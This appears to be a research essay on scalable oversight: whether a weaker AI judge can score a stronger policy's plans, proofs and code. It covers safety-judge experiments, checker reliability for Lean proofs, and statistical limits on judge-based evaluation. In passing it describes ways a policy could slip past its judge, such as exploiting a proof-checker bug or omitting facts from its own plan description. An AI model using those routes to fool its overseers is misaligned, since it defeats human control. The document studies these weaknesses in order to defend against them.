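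Simon Blackburn, another non-cognitivist, grants that no natural feature unites everything people call "funny" or "gross" but denies that this matters. He thinks consistency requires only that people worry when they react differently to two cases and can't find a relevant difference. A judge that blocked the hospital merger but approved a merger of two schools with the same effect on teachers would have to find a difference or change a verdict. Blackburn also thinks important thick terms, including "cruel" and "courageous", do have a recognizable descriptive range, because otherwise people would not know which facts to mention when urging someone to act.

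The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* describes a later proposal by Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka. On their analysis, to call a distribution "just" is to say that it is good and that some properties, which the word doesn't specify, make it good. "Exploitative" could similarly mean that a plan is bad because of something in how it profits from other people's weak position, and moral judgment would have to determine what that something is. This analysis keeps description and evaluation distinct while explaining why an outsider with no grasp of the values would fail. But it also means a predictor couldn't finish before scoring began, since deciding whether the merger counts as exploitative already takes some evaluation.

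The disentangling argument therefore weakens the case for the division of labour less than its reputation suggests. Even Millgram, who rejects the distinction between facts and values, doubts in *Thick Ethical Concepts and the Fact-Value Distinction* that thick concepts refute it. The argument does give good reason to doubt that a short neutral phrase can always replace a thick word. A predictor that writes "the merger exploits nurses" has already scored the plan, but writing only "average pay falls by 2%" would leave out facts the scorer needs. A useful forecast would also include how many nurses could find work elsewhere, what the group will do with the savings and whether it could afford to keep pay where it is.

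### Where values enter the forecast

Even a purely numerical forecast depends on values, because someone has to choose which numbers to include. The merger will affect profits, waiting times, pay, journeys to work and thousands of other things. If the predictor leaves out journeys to work as unimportant, they can't affect the score, however much weight the scorer would have given them. Williams makes the related point that people's view of what a situation is depends partly on the ethical options they can see in it.

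Values also affect how much detail a predictor should give about an outcome. An average pay cut of 2% might mean that all 1,000 nurses lose 2% of their pay, or that 100 night nurses lose 20% and the rest lose nothing. If all the nurses start on the same pay and harm is proportional to the loss, the two are equally bad. But large losses may be disproportionately bad. If harm grows with the square of the loss, the total is 1,000 × 2² = 4,000 in the first case and 100 × 20² = 40,000 in the second. Reporting only the average leaves out this tenfold difference, and a predictor can't determine that the difference matters without some information about the scorer's values.

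Deciding when there is enough evidence raises a similar problem, which philosophers of science have debated since the mid-twentieth century. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists must make value judgments as part of their work. Henschen sets out the reasoning in *How Strong Is the Argument from Inductive Risk?* Scientists' work includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses. Since evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, they have to decide whether it is probable enough to accept, and that decision depends on value judgments. Carl Hempel called the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk".

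Suppose that accepting a false hypothesis costs L, rejecting a true one costs G, and the hypothesis has probability p. Accepting it has the lower expected cost when (1 − p)L is less than pG, or

p > L / (L + G)

*Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) illustrates Rudner's point with batches of roller-skate ball bearings and polio vaccine. If wrongly accepting the bearings is nine times as bad as wrongly rejecting them, a manufacturer should accept them when the probability that they are sound is above 90%. If wrongly accepting the vaccine is 9,999 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the threshold is 99.99%. The same evidence could justify accepting the bearings and rejecting the vaccine.

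Jeffrey disagreed with Rudner and argued that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. They should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. The same probability that a vaccine contains no active virus might be high enough for inoculating monkeys but too low for inoculating children, so no single threshold for accepting the hypothesis could suit both decisions. Jeffrey did not consider this a fully satisfactory account of science, but it matches the split between predictor and scorer almost exactly.

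Defenders of Rudner can answer that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has already accepted other claims, such as that certain records can be trusted and that no more are needed. A predictor also has to decide which outcomes are probable enough to mention. Suppose it keeps its forecast short by listing only those with at least a 1% chance, which is safe only if none of the omitted outcomes is very bad. In the earlier example of two plans, a 0.8% chance of disaster would make Plan A worth 0.992 × 10 − 0.008 × 1000 = 1.92 points, less than the 5 that Plan B gains for certain. But the predictor will leave out the disaster, so the scorer will give Plan A the full 10 points and choose it.

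Later philosophers have mostly tried to say *how* values may influence science. Elliott discusses a distinction, associated with Heather Douglas, between direct and indirect roles. Values play a direct role when someone treats them as reasons to accept a claim, and an indirect role when they only affect how much evidence the claim needs. The possibility that patients will die if the forecast is wrong is a good reason to check it more carefully, but the hospital group's wish for the merger to go ahead is no reason to forecast a small pay cut. A predictor can limit values to the indirect role and still report honest probabilities, but the scorer has to tell it which mistakes would be worst.

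### Where facts enter the score

The value half of a judgment also depends on facts, and some of these, such as whether people consented, are not consequences of the action. Two mergers could lead to identical pay, but in one the nurses voted for the deal and in the other nobody asked them. The vote would change many people's verdict, unless the nurses cast it without having seen the pay forecast. A scorer that reads only a description of the aftermath would miss this, so the "outcome" it scores has to include what people knew and agreed to beforehand.

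Intention matters in a similar way. In Putnam's example, the young person might have lost just as much through a careless friend, but the friend would not have been cruel. The hospital group might buy its rival to leave nurses with nowhere else to go, or to save a bankrupt hospital from closing, and pay could fall by 2% in both cases. When a language model draws up the plan, evidence of its purpose may exist only in its reasoning or internal activity, which the judge may be unable to read.

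Scoring also depends on who counts as harmed. If the nurses' pay rises by 3% with the merger but would have risen by 5% without it, they end up with more than they have now but less than they would have had. Whether this counts as harm depends on which comparison is right, which is a question of values, but the second comparison requires another forecast. Jeffrey's vaccine example assumes that harm to monkeys matters less than harm to children. How much an animal's pain matters is a question of value, but even a judge with excellent principles will score the outcome wrongly if it is mistaken about whether the animal can feel pain, which is a question of fact.

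In some new cases, ordinary norms don't settle what to do even when the facts are clear. Suppose the merged hospital wants to comfort dementia patients at night with a synthetic copy of a retired nurse's voice. The nurse has agreed, the patients are calmer, and most of them believe the nurse is in the room. Norms about honesty count against the plan and norms about comfort count in favour of it, and people have little experience weighing the two in a case like this. Learning more about the patients may not resolve this kind of moral novelty. Williams thought some disagreements at the margins of a thick concept might be impossible to resolve, and doubted that even a good theory of human nature would leave only one acceptable way to live.

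Language models predict social norms better than individual people do, but this finding came from everyday situations that Americans already had views about, so it is weak evidence of how well models would judge situations that raise new moral questions. A policy that can do things nobody could do before is likely to propose more plans that raise such questions, so a judge could face them more often as policies improve.

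### The case that scoring does not fall behind

There is nevertheless a strong argument that outcome scoring needs little more than ordinary moral competence. A policy may learn far more chemistry than its judge, but this doesn't change what is bad about poisoning a patient. Jurors who couldn't design a bridge can decide that an engineer was negligent once they hear that the engineer knowingly ignored a crack. Most thick concepts don't take special expertise to use, and Williams observed that people who have learned one often agree spontaneously about new cases. Language models seem to have much of this competence already. If it is enough for scoring, the capability gap matters mainly for prediction, and a weak judge with a good description of the outcome could supervise a much stronger policy.

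This is probably right for familiar outcomes, but the argument depends heavily on a good description. The jurors can judge the case because lawyers and expert witnesses have already worked out that the crack matters and explained why. A person or model with both technical knowledge and a sense of what the judge would care about has to do the same for the judge, in terms it can follow. Ordinary competence is also less reliable on questions of degree, such as how many times worse a disaster is than a small loss.

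If people have no settled view about the synthetic nurse, a more capable judge has no accepted answer to find either. Moral novelty is therefore a weak objection to using a judge that is less capable than the policy. In such a case the judge should pass the question to people with the authority to decide it, which requires it to recognize that the case is unsettled.

### Changing the rules while the record stays the same

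If facts and values separate inside a language model, we should be able to change the model's standard without changing how it reads the facts. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) ran a relevant experiment in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* They gave judges written safety rules and records of what AI agents had done, and asked whether each agent had behaved safely. They then changed the rules and kept the records the same.

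In one part of the experiment, the judges saw a strict and a lenient version of rules about the same six kinds of misconduct. The strict version used phrases such as "must not" and "no exceptions" and required the answer "unsafe" when in doubt. The lenient version used phrases such as "should avoid" and favored "safe" in borderline cases. In another part, the researchers changed only the wording by rearranging sentences, substituting synonyms or moving exceptions to the front. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite kept the original meaning.

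Language models sometimes give different answers to the same prompt, so the researchers also ran the original prompt three times and measured how often the verdicts disagreed. They subtracted this rate from the rate at which verdicts changed under the equivalent rules.

| Judge | Verdicts that changed between strict and lenient rules | Disagreement between identical runs | Additional changes under equivalent rules |
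|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 6.8% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 1.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0% | 6.3% | −0.8% |

The judges responded to how strict the rules were. Of the 516 verdicts that changed between the strict and lenient rules, 515 went from "unsafe" to "safe". Equivalent versions of the rules had a much smaller effect. For GPT-5.4-mini, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-5.6-sol, the only frontier model in the test, changed its verdicts slightly less often under equivalent rules than between identical runs. Moving exceptions to the front of the rules had the largest effect on DeepSeek-V3.2, changing an additional 9.1% of its verdicts.

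Weng and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that the judges respond about as strongly to cosmetic changes as to real ones. The real change altered at least 32% of each judge's verdicts, while no cosmetic change altered more than about 10% beyond the baseline. They also rate GPT-5.6-sol as "fragile", largely because 31% of its changed verdicts came from clear cases under equivalent rules. But three of the five kinds of rewrite were equivalent, and half the cases in the main sample that had ambiguity labels were clear. Changes spread evenly across the test would therefore produce a figure of about 30%, so 31% is weak evidence of a special problem with wording.

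The one-way shift from "unsafe" to "safe" is also weaker evidence of clean separation than it looks, because the strict and lenient rules differ in more than how much harm they tolerate. Under the strict rules, sharing a user's data is unsafe unless the user explicitly authorized that exact recipient. Under the lenient rules, it is unsafe if the agent has clear evidence that the user did *not* authorize the recipient, or if it causes significant harm. When the record doesn't mention authorization, the strict rules count the sharing as unsafe, while the lenient rules may allow it. The verdict can therefore change because the burden of proof has moved, even if the judge's view of how bad the harm is stays the same. The two sets of rules differ on Rudner's question of how much evidence is enough.

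In at least one case, rewording the rules seems to have changed how the judge described the facts. An agent had republished public health information from a website. When the sentences of the rules were rearranged, DeepSeek-V3.2 described this as harmless retrieval and paraphrasing for educational purposes and labeled it safe. When synonyms were substituted, it described the same act as posting copyrighted material without checking for permission and labeled it unsafe. This is a single example, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict, but the result is what one would expect if the judge's rules influence which facts it picks out.

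A cleaner test would have the judge describe the record before seeing any rules, then apply different rules to that fixed description. If the verdicts still moved in the right direction and no longer changed with the wording, the instability would come from how the judge reads the record. But a description written without the rules might omit a fact that the rules make important, such as whether the user authorized the recipient.

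### When separation is good enough

Most philosophers accept that two cases can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. Blomberg treats this assumption, called supervenience, as uncontroversial, and it is compatible with everything McDowell and Williams claimed about thick concepts. It implies that a sufficiently complete neutral description of an outcome would determine its score, provided it has a settled one. The disentangling argument therefore doesn't refute the formula that multiplies probabilities by values. But a complete description of a hospital merger would be too long for anyone to write or read, and any shorter one depends on a judgment about what to leave out.

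Separating facts from values is therefore a working approximation, and how well it works depends on whether the scorer can influence the description. Before the predictor starts the merger forecast, the scorer could give it questions to answer, such as what will happen to the worst-paid nurses and how likely patient deaths are, however small the probability. After reading the forecast, the scorer could add more questions, such as whether the nurses knew about the pay cut when they voted. The predictor would answer without using words like "exploitative", and the scorer would decide whether those words apply. The description would no longer be finished before evaluation starts, but a developer could still check the probabilities and the values separately.

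The approximation fails when the judge can't get answers to such questions, or doesn't know enough to ask them. If the policy writes the only description of its plan, it can leave out the night nurses, and the judge may never think to ask about them. If nobody can establish what the nurses understood or why the policy chose the plan, the judge will have to guess at facts that are decisive under its values. Replacing the judge with one that has better values would not help in either case.

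## When checking work is easier than producing it: proofs, code and plans

A judge that doesn't know which questions to ask about a plan might still do its job if checking work takes less skill than producing it. A sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the finished grid in a minute. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. Where the gap is wide enough, a judge can tell good work from bad even if it couldn't have produced good work itself.

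*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan et al., 2026) defines a generation-verification gap for a model that judges its own work. The model writes N responses to each prompt and picks the one it considers best. G is the average quality of a single response, and V is the average quality of the picks. The model has a gap if V − G is greater than zero for some N.

One experiment tested whether models can judge short fiction better than they write it, using two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Each model compared its own stories in pairs and picked the one that won most often. GPT-5.2, used as a proxy for ground truth, then compared the picks with unselected stories from the same model. The picks won more than half the time even when the model had only two stories to choose from. They won more often as the number of stories grew, and the larger model gained more than the smaller one.

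A model can easily have a gap in this sense. Suppose it gets 30% of questions right and makes two independent attempts at each. Both attempts are right 9% of the time, and exactly one is right 42% of the time. If the model picks the right one in 80% of those mixed pairs, its picks are correct 0.09 + 0.42 × 0.8 = 42.6% of the time, a gap of 12.6 points. In the other 49% of cases both attempts are wrong, so its pick is wrong too. Choosing between answers this well is good enough for training, which compares responses to the same prompt, but a judge that approves single actions has to detect when every option is bad. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) makes the same distinction, noting that a system that can verify answers can also choose between them, but that the reverse isn't necessarily true.

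The definition also doesn't cover a judge weaker than the policy, though a training experiment by Motwani and colleagues provides some evidence on this. They froze one copy of Qwen3-4B as the judge and trained another copy, the policy, on the judge's pairwise verdicts. People preferred the trained policy's writing to the original model's 70.5% of the time, so the judge had kept giving useful verdicts on a writer better than itself. The researchers had to introduce the judging criteria one at a time to get this result. With a fixed rubric and absolute scores, the reward climbed almost to its maximum while the writing stopped improving.

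For some tasks, checking an answer is as hard as producing it, or harder. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it. Generation also gets easier as the number of acceptable answers grows. It is easy to draw two networks that differ, for instance by giving them different numbers of connections, but in general much harder to tell whether two given networks are the same one with its points rearranged. For factual recall, the gap between checking and producing seems to depend on training. *The Future of Facts* (2026) used invented facts to control a model's exposure to each one, and found a robust gap only within a certain range of exposure.

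The table below orders five kinds of work from the easiest to check to the hardest.

| Kind of work | What does the checking | What a pass establishes | What remains for judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A small proof-checking program | The stated theorem follows from the axioms | Whether the statement means what people intended |
| Code with tests | A computer that runs the tests | The code behaves correctly in the tested cases | How it behaves elsewhere, and whether others can maintain it |
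| Answer with a reference | A comparison with a known answer | The two answers agree | Whether the reference is right, and whether different wording means the same thing |
| Written argument | A reader who follows the steps | The reader found no mistake | Whether the reader missed one |
| Plan nobody has carried out | A reader's expectations about the world | The reader expects the plan to work | What will happen, and what the plan leaves out |

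### A 17-million-line proof

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that every point where the zeta function equals zero, apart from the negative even numbers, has a real part of exactly ½. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day by the communities behind Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct.

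They could do this within a day because nobody had to understand the proof. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that every Lean proof must pass a small trusted program called the kernel. The kernel only confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Others have written independent checkers that do the same job. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one of them, con-leche, accepted all 1,468,418 definitions and theorems in the exported proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds, using 64 parallel threads. Another, nanoda, took just under 28 minutes.

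The checkers don't search for proofs, so the capability gap, measured by the ability to find proofs, is about as wide as it could be. They can still judge a proof because, as *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) explains, the writer has to discover a series of deductions that leads from the assumptions to the conclusion, while a checker only has to confirm that each deduction is valid.

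A checker can have bugs, and a policy could exploit one to pass off a false proof. AI agents found several bugs in Lean's kernel and in other checkers during 2026, though Breitner had not seen an agent exploit one without being asked to. One defence is to run several checkers written in different programming languages, since they are unlikely to share a mistake. Another is to prove the checker correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how Claude wrote a checker called con-leche under Breitner's close supervision, along with a proof that con-leche's method can't accept a proof of a falsehood if standard set theory is consistent. The official kernel then checked that proof. Letting a powerful model help build its own judge is reasonable here because a much simpler program could check the result.

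### What the theorem says

The checkers establish that the proof proves the theorem as written in Lean, but a person has to read the statement to confirm that it is the Riemann hypothesis. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts about twenty lines that a reader needs to understand for the hypothesis and four related theorems in the same release.

Even a one-line statement can contain a mistake. The formal statement comes from Mathlib, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) presented it more than a year before the proof. According to Artificial Wasteland, Loeffler's first version didn't exclude the number 1, where zeta has no value. Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's zeta has an arbitrary one there, about −0.977. If that value had been 0, the number 1 would have counted as a zero in the wrong place and the statement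 would have been trivially false. Two other mathematicians spotted the problem.

A statement that is true but weaker than people think is more dangerous than one that is false by accident, because Lean will reject any attempt to prove the false one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, examines 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Lean code accompanied 290 of the theorems, but in around 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who took "checked in Lean" to mean that the whole paper had been checked would be mistaken.

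The statement is also harder to read when its concepts are new to the library. Experts had already examined the definitions used in the Riemann hypothesis, but the company Axiom's machine-checked classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. A policy that invents its own concepts could therefore leave its judge with a lot to read, even if a program checks every step of the proof.

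### What tests miss in code

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the correct one. As Wei describes it, someone who understands the problem does the hard work of preparing the check once, and a computer can then check any number of solutions. But tests cover only the requirements their writers thought to include. *The Verification Horizon* describes every verifier for coding agents as "only a proxy for human intent".

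METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured the difference in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models write patches for 500 real issues from open-source projects and an automated grader runs tests on each patch. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. They said whether they would merge each patch, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

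Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so the researchers also showed them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. The researchers therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this correction, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated grader. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

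Many of the rejected patches were badly written or didn't follow the project's standards. Others broke other code, and some didn't fix the reported problem, which the tests were supposed to catch. The study tested only first drafts, written without feedback, and newer models may do better. But the 68% figure shows that even experts don't reliably approve work their own projects had accepted, so judging patches that pass the tests is partly a matter of taste.

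Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports on a language-model judge that rated 54 codebases from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability and robustness. One codebase contained a service that kept reserving memory in a busy loop and never released it, which crashes the program under sustained load. The judge gave it 4 for robustness and praised its conventional naming, while a human expert gave it 1. Another contained working passwords and code that silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 and praised the error handling as defensive.

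Wahi calls the second mistake misvaluation because the judge had identified the code and roughly what it did. It could equally be a failure to predict consequences. A judge may recognize that the code suppresses errors without predicting that an engineer will be searching for a fault months later with no record of what went wrong. The score alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

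Attempts to correct the judge had little effect. Its instructions were rewritten four times, with tighter definitions and score caps for known defects, but its exact agreement with the reference ratings stayed at 43% to 46%, no better than at the start. In a further round, the judge had to write its reasons before its score, and agreement rose to 52%. This is weak evidence that the change helped, because the gain over the previous round was five codebases out of 54, and a model had supplied the reference ratings for 39 of the 54. The judge was also poor to begin with. In an early prototype, a software fault gave every codebase a 3, and those ratings were closer to the reference than the working judge's.

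### Answers with a reference and arguments without one

A reference answer helps a weak judge a lot, as it did when GPT-4 graded elementary mathematics for Zheng and colleagues. But the reference must be right, and the judge must recognize a correct answer in different words. Each condition failed in a case from Wahi's work on contracts. In one, a model correctly objected to a clause, but the judge marked it wrong because its explanation lacked a phrase from the reference. In the other, a data-processing error had labelled a contract as compliant, so the judge marked the model wrong for noticing that mandatory tax clauses were missing.

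Without a reference, the judge has to read the argument and decide whether it holds. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested this on solutions to very hard mathematics problems. Three models wrote solutions, human annotators marked each step as right or wrong, and each model then marked its own steps. On all but a few problems, the models were better at marking steps than at writing correct ones. A model that marked every step as right would score the same on both, because its marks would be correct exactly where its steps were. The result therefore shows that models catch some of their own mistakes, but not that they catch most of them.

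A judge may also detect a flaw without being able to explain it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticize summaries, and compared this skill with the models' ability to write good answers and to tell good answers from bad. Their measurements suggested that even large models could detect flaws that they could not or did not describe. A judge's score can therefore contain information missing from its stated reasons. In Wahi's example of the discarded errors, by contrast, the judge described a flaw accurately but didn't recognize it as one.

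### Plans that nobody has carried out

Most plans have no tests or reference answer. In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) studied how well models write plans and how well a model can judge them. Forty-seven business experts wrote 413 tasks of about 200 words each, based on cases from their own careers in Europe. For each task, the expert also wrote a checklist of 5 to 10 things that a good answer would include. For a staffing decision in Germany, one item might be to consult the works council, which represents employees.

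Six leading models answered every task. Two experts, who didn't know each answer's source, rated it from 1 to 5 on five qualities such as reasoning and actionability, marked it against the checklist and ranked it against the others. An answer "solved" a task if its average rating was at least 3 and it met at least 60% of the checklist. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, solved 56.9% of the tasks and the weakest, Mistral Large, solved 18.4%. Answers written by human experts solved 92.4%.

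That comparison is biased in the humans' favour. The experts answered only 33 of the tasks, which they had written themselves, so they knew what the checklists required. Task writers also had to revise every task until a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of its checklist, which made the checklists more likely to include items that models tend to leave out. The study is still good evidence that the models often omitted things an experienced manager would include.

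The researchers then gave the same job to a language-model judge, DeepSeek v4-Pro. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and averages 0 when they are unrelated. Tau between the judge and individual experts was 0.47 to 0.51, depending on whether the rankings came from preferences, ratings or checklists. Between two experts, it was only 0.34 to 0.43. The judge also put the six models in the same overall order as the experts.

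| Model | Experts' average rating | AI judge's average rating | Checklist met, per experts | Checklist met, per AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9% | 34.5% |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

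Arnal and colleagues conclude that the judge can't replace experts, noting that it overrated the three best models and underrated the three worst. They attribute its high agreement with experts to this wider spread of scores. A wider spread alone can't explain the agreement, because Kendall's tau depends only on order, and stretching a scale leaves the order unchanged. But the agreement is still unimpressive, because individual experts' rankings are noisy. A judge that ranked the models by general quality, in nearly the same order every time, could agree with each expert better than the experts agree with one another, without detecting the flaws in any particular plan.

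Nobody carried out the plans, either. The experts' ratings show whether a plan meets a professional standard, which is a reasonable guide to whether a familiar kind of plan will work. They are a less reliable guide when the plan is unusual and comes from a policy that predicts more of its consequences than the experts do.

### Why plans are hard to check

A formal proof is correct if every step is correct, and each step depends only on fixed rules and earlier lines. A plan has no such rules. The hospital's plan for its drug tables might be to back up the old ones, merge them, run the tests, notify the staff and switch over. Whether "notify the staff" succeeds depends on who reads the notice, which can't be determined from the plan's text. Small doubts about each step also add up over a long plan.

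The more serious difficulty is that a judge may miss what a plan leaves out. If someone removes a necessary step from a formal proof, a later step no longer follows, and the checker finds the gap without knowing what should fill it. But suppose the hospital's infusion pumps also read drug names from the old tables, and the plan doesn't mention them. Every step in the plan is still sensible and none of them points to the omission, so the judge will find the mistake only if it knows about the pumps or thinks to ask what else uses the tables.

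Once someone mentions the pumps, the judge can easily confirm the problem. The alignment researcher Jan Leike says in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that it is much easier to decide whether a reported bug in code is real than to find it. This is the main reason to give a judge a critic. A critic can show that a plan is bad by finding one serious omission, but finding none doesn't show that the plan is good, because the critic may have missed one.

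A checklist makes omissions easier for a judge to find because it lists what a plan should cover. For example, a judge with the works council on its list could check whether a plan mentioned the council without knowing German employment practice. The experts could write such lists because they had handled similar cases. If a more capable policy proposes something nobody has tried, there may be no one who can write the list.

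Developers can still use proofs and tests to check parts of a plan. A proof checker could confirm that the merged table preserves every dose in the old ones, and tests could confirm that the ordering software still runs. The judge could then focus on the parts of the plan that involve the pumps and the nurses.

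## The statistical limit on measuring a model better than its judge

When proofs and tests can't settle whether a policy's answers are good, a developer may still want to estimate how often they are. Having experts check every answer costs too much, so the developer might have them check a small sample and leave the rest to a language-model judge. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge no more accurate than the policy can at best halve the number of expert labels needed, no matter how many answers it grades.

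### Describing a judge's mistakes

The proof covers evaluations with two possible verdicts. Each answer has a true score of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the judge also scores it 1 or 0. The true score could instead record whether a response was safe, or whether experts preferred it to another model's.

Suppose a policy answers 2,000 questions and gets 90% of them right:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
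|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 1,575 | 225 | 1,800 |
| Wrong answers | 75 | 125 | 200 |
| All answers | 1,650 | 350 | 2,000 |

The judge's true positive rate is the share of right answers it accepts, 1,575 out of 1,800, or 0.875. Its true negative rate is the share of wrong answers it rejects, 125 out of 200, or 0.625. Agreement is the share of all verdicts that match the truth, and judge bias is the judge's average score minus the true average. If b is the policy's accuracy, p the true positive rate and q the true negative rate, then

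agreement = bp + (1 − b)q = 0.85

judge bias = (1 − b)(1 − q) − b(1 − p) = −0.075

A developer who relied on this judge alone would report an accuracy of 82.5% instead of 90%, and collecting more of its verdicts would reduce the random error in that estimate but not the bias.

### Correcting many verdicts with a few true ones

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that removes this bias. The judge scores a large set of answers, and both the judge and experts score a second, much smaller set. On the small set, the developer subtracts the judge's average score from the experts' average to estimate how far off the judge is, then adds the difference to the judge's average on the large set. In the example, this gives 82.5% plus about 7.5 points, or roughly 90%.

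The corrected estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average whatever mistakes the judge makes. Any single estimate will still have some error, because the correction depends on which answers the experts happened to label.

In this example, the simple correction is worse than ignoring the judge. The true scores have a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, but the differences between true scores and verdicts have a variance of about 0.144. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, a corrected estimate from 1,000 expert labels would be only as precise as a plain average of 623 labels. A weighted average of the corrected estimate and the plain average of the expert labels avoids this loss. With the best weight, which here is about 0.31 on the corrected estimate, adding the judge never makes the estimate less precise.

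### Why the judge at most doubles the value of a label

With that weight, the judge multiplies the effective number of expert labels by at most

1 / (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true scores. Dorner and colleagues proved that no other unbiased method does better with the same kind of random sample. If a is the share of answers the judge accepts,

r² = b/(1 − b) × (p − a)² / (a(1 − a))

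For the judge in the table, this is 9 × 0.05² / (0.825 × 0.175), or about 0.156. The multiplier is 1.185, so 1,000 expert labels give the precision of about 1,185. The standard error of the estimate falls from 0.95 percentage points to 0.87.

Their main theorem is that if agreement is at least 0.5 and no higher than the policy's accuracy, r² is at most 0.5, so the multiplier is at most 2. Measuring a good policy's accuracy amounts to counting its mistakes. Under this condition, the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the policy, so the count is very noisy.

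A judge gets closest to the limit if it rejects every wrong answer and errs only by rejecting some right ones. Suppose the policy gets 90 answers out of 100 right, and the judge rejects the 10 wrong ones along with 10 right ones. The judge then agrees with the correct labels 90% of the time, which equals the policy's accuracy, and the multiplier is 1.8. The multiplier approaches 2 only as both the policy and the judge approach 100% accuracy.

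The condition covers more judges than "weaker than the policy" suggests. A judge that accepted everything would agree with the truth as often as the policy is correct, so the theorem applies to any judge that agrees with the truth no more often than that. When the policy is very reliable, this includes judges most people would call excellent. Suppose 99.9% of an agent's actions are safe, and the judge correctly classifies 99% of the safe actions and 99% of the unsafe ones. It will reject about ten safe actions for every unsafe one it catches, and combining its verdicts with 1,000 expert labels will give an estimate about as precise as 1,097 expert labels alone would.

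High agreement doesn't guarantee any saving. If a policy is right 95% of the time and a judge accepts 95% of its answers at random, the judge has no bias on average and agrees with the truth on 90.5% of answers. But its verdicts contain no information about which answers are right, so the multiplier is 1.

This limit applies to measuring a policy, not to training one. A policy can improve past its judge, as it did in the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, even if the judge can't accurately estimate how many attempts are correct.

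### How a judge can rank better models lower

Developers often want to know only which of two models is better. A bias that lowered both scores equally wouldn't affect that comparison, but a judge's bias can differ between the two models.

In the worst case, a judge that is less accurate than the models it marks reverses their ranking. Suppose a judge marks 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and its own answers are right on 80. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more. Model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more, so the true scores are 85 and 95. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, it accepts a model's answer if the model is also wrong, since there are only two options, and rejects it if the model is right. The judge therefore accepts 95 of A's answers (the 80 they both get right and the 15 they both get wrong) and only 85 of B's.

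The proof assumes that every model is right wherever the judge is. Earlier work cited by Dorner and colleagues found that real classifiers come fairly close to this, with the more accurate of two classifiers being right on most of the cases the other gets right, plus some additional ones. Expert labels can correct the reversal, but the judge then adds very little, because the multiplier in this situation is at most 1.125.

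A more accurate judge wouldn't prevent the reversal. If the judge were right on 99% of the questions, it would still reverse the order of two models that answered all of those and some of the remaining 1% correctly. Agreement limits only the size of the bias. With 85% agreement, a judge might overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15, so its ranking is guaranteed to be correct only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points. For models two points apart, the judge would need more than 99% agreement on each.

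Conversely, a judge with low agreement can rank models well if its mistakes don't depend on which model it is judging. Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge whose answer key was right on only 60% of questions and had a random wrong answer for the rest. The judge preserved the ranking almost perfectly. A judge that reads a model's reasoning may also detect errors in its own answer, so a complete reversal of the ranking is less likely in ordinary use than when the judge relies on its own answer key.

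### Checks on real models

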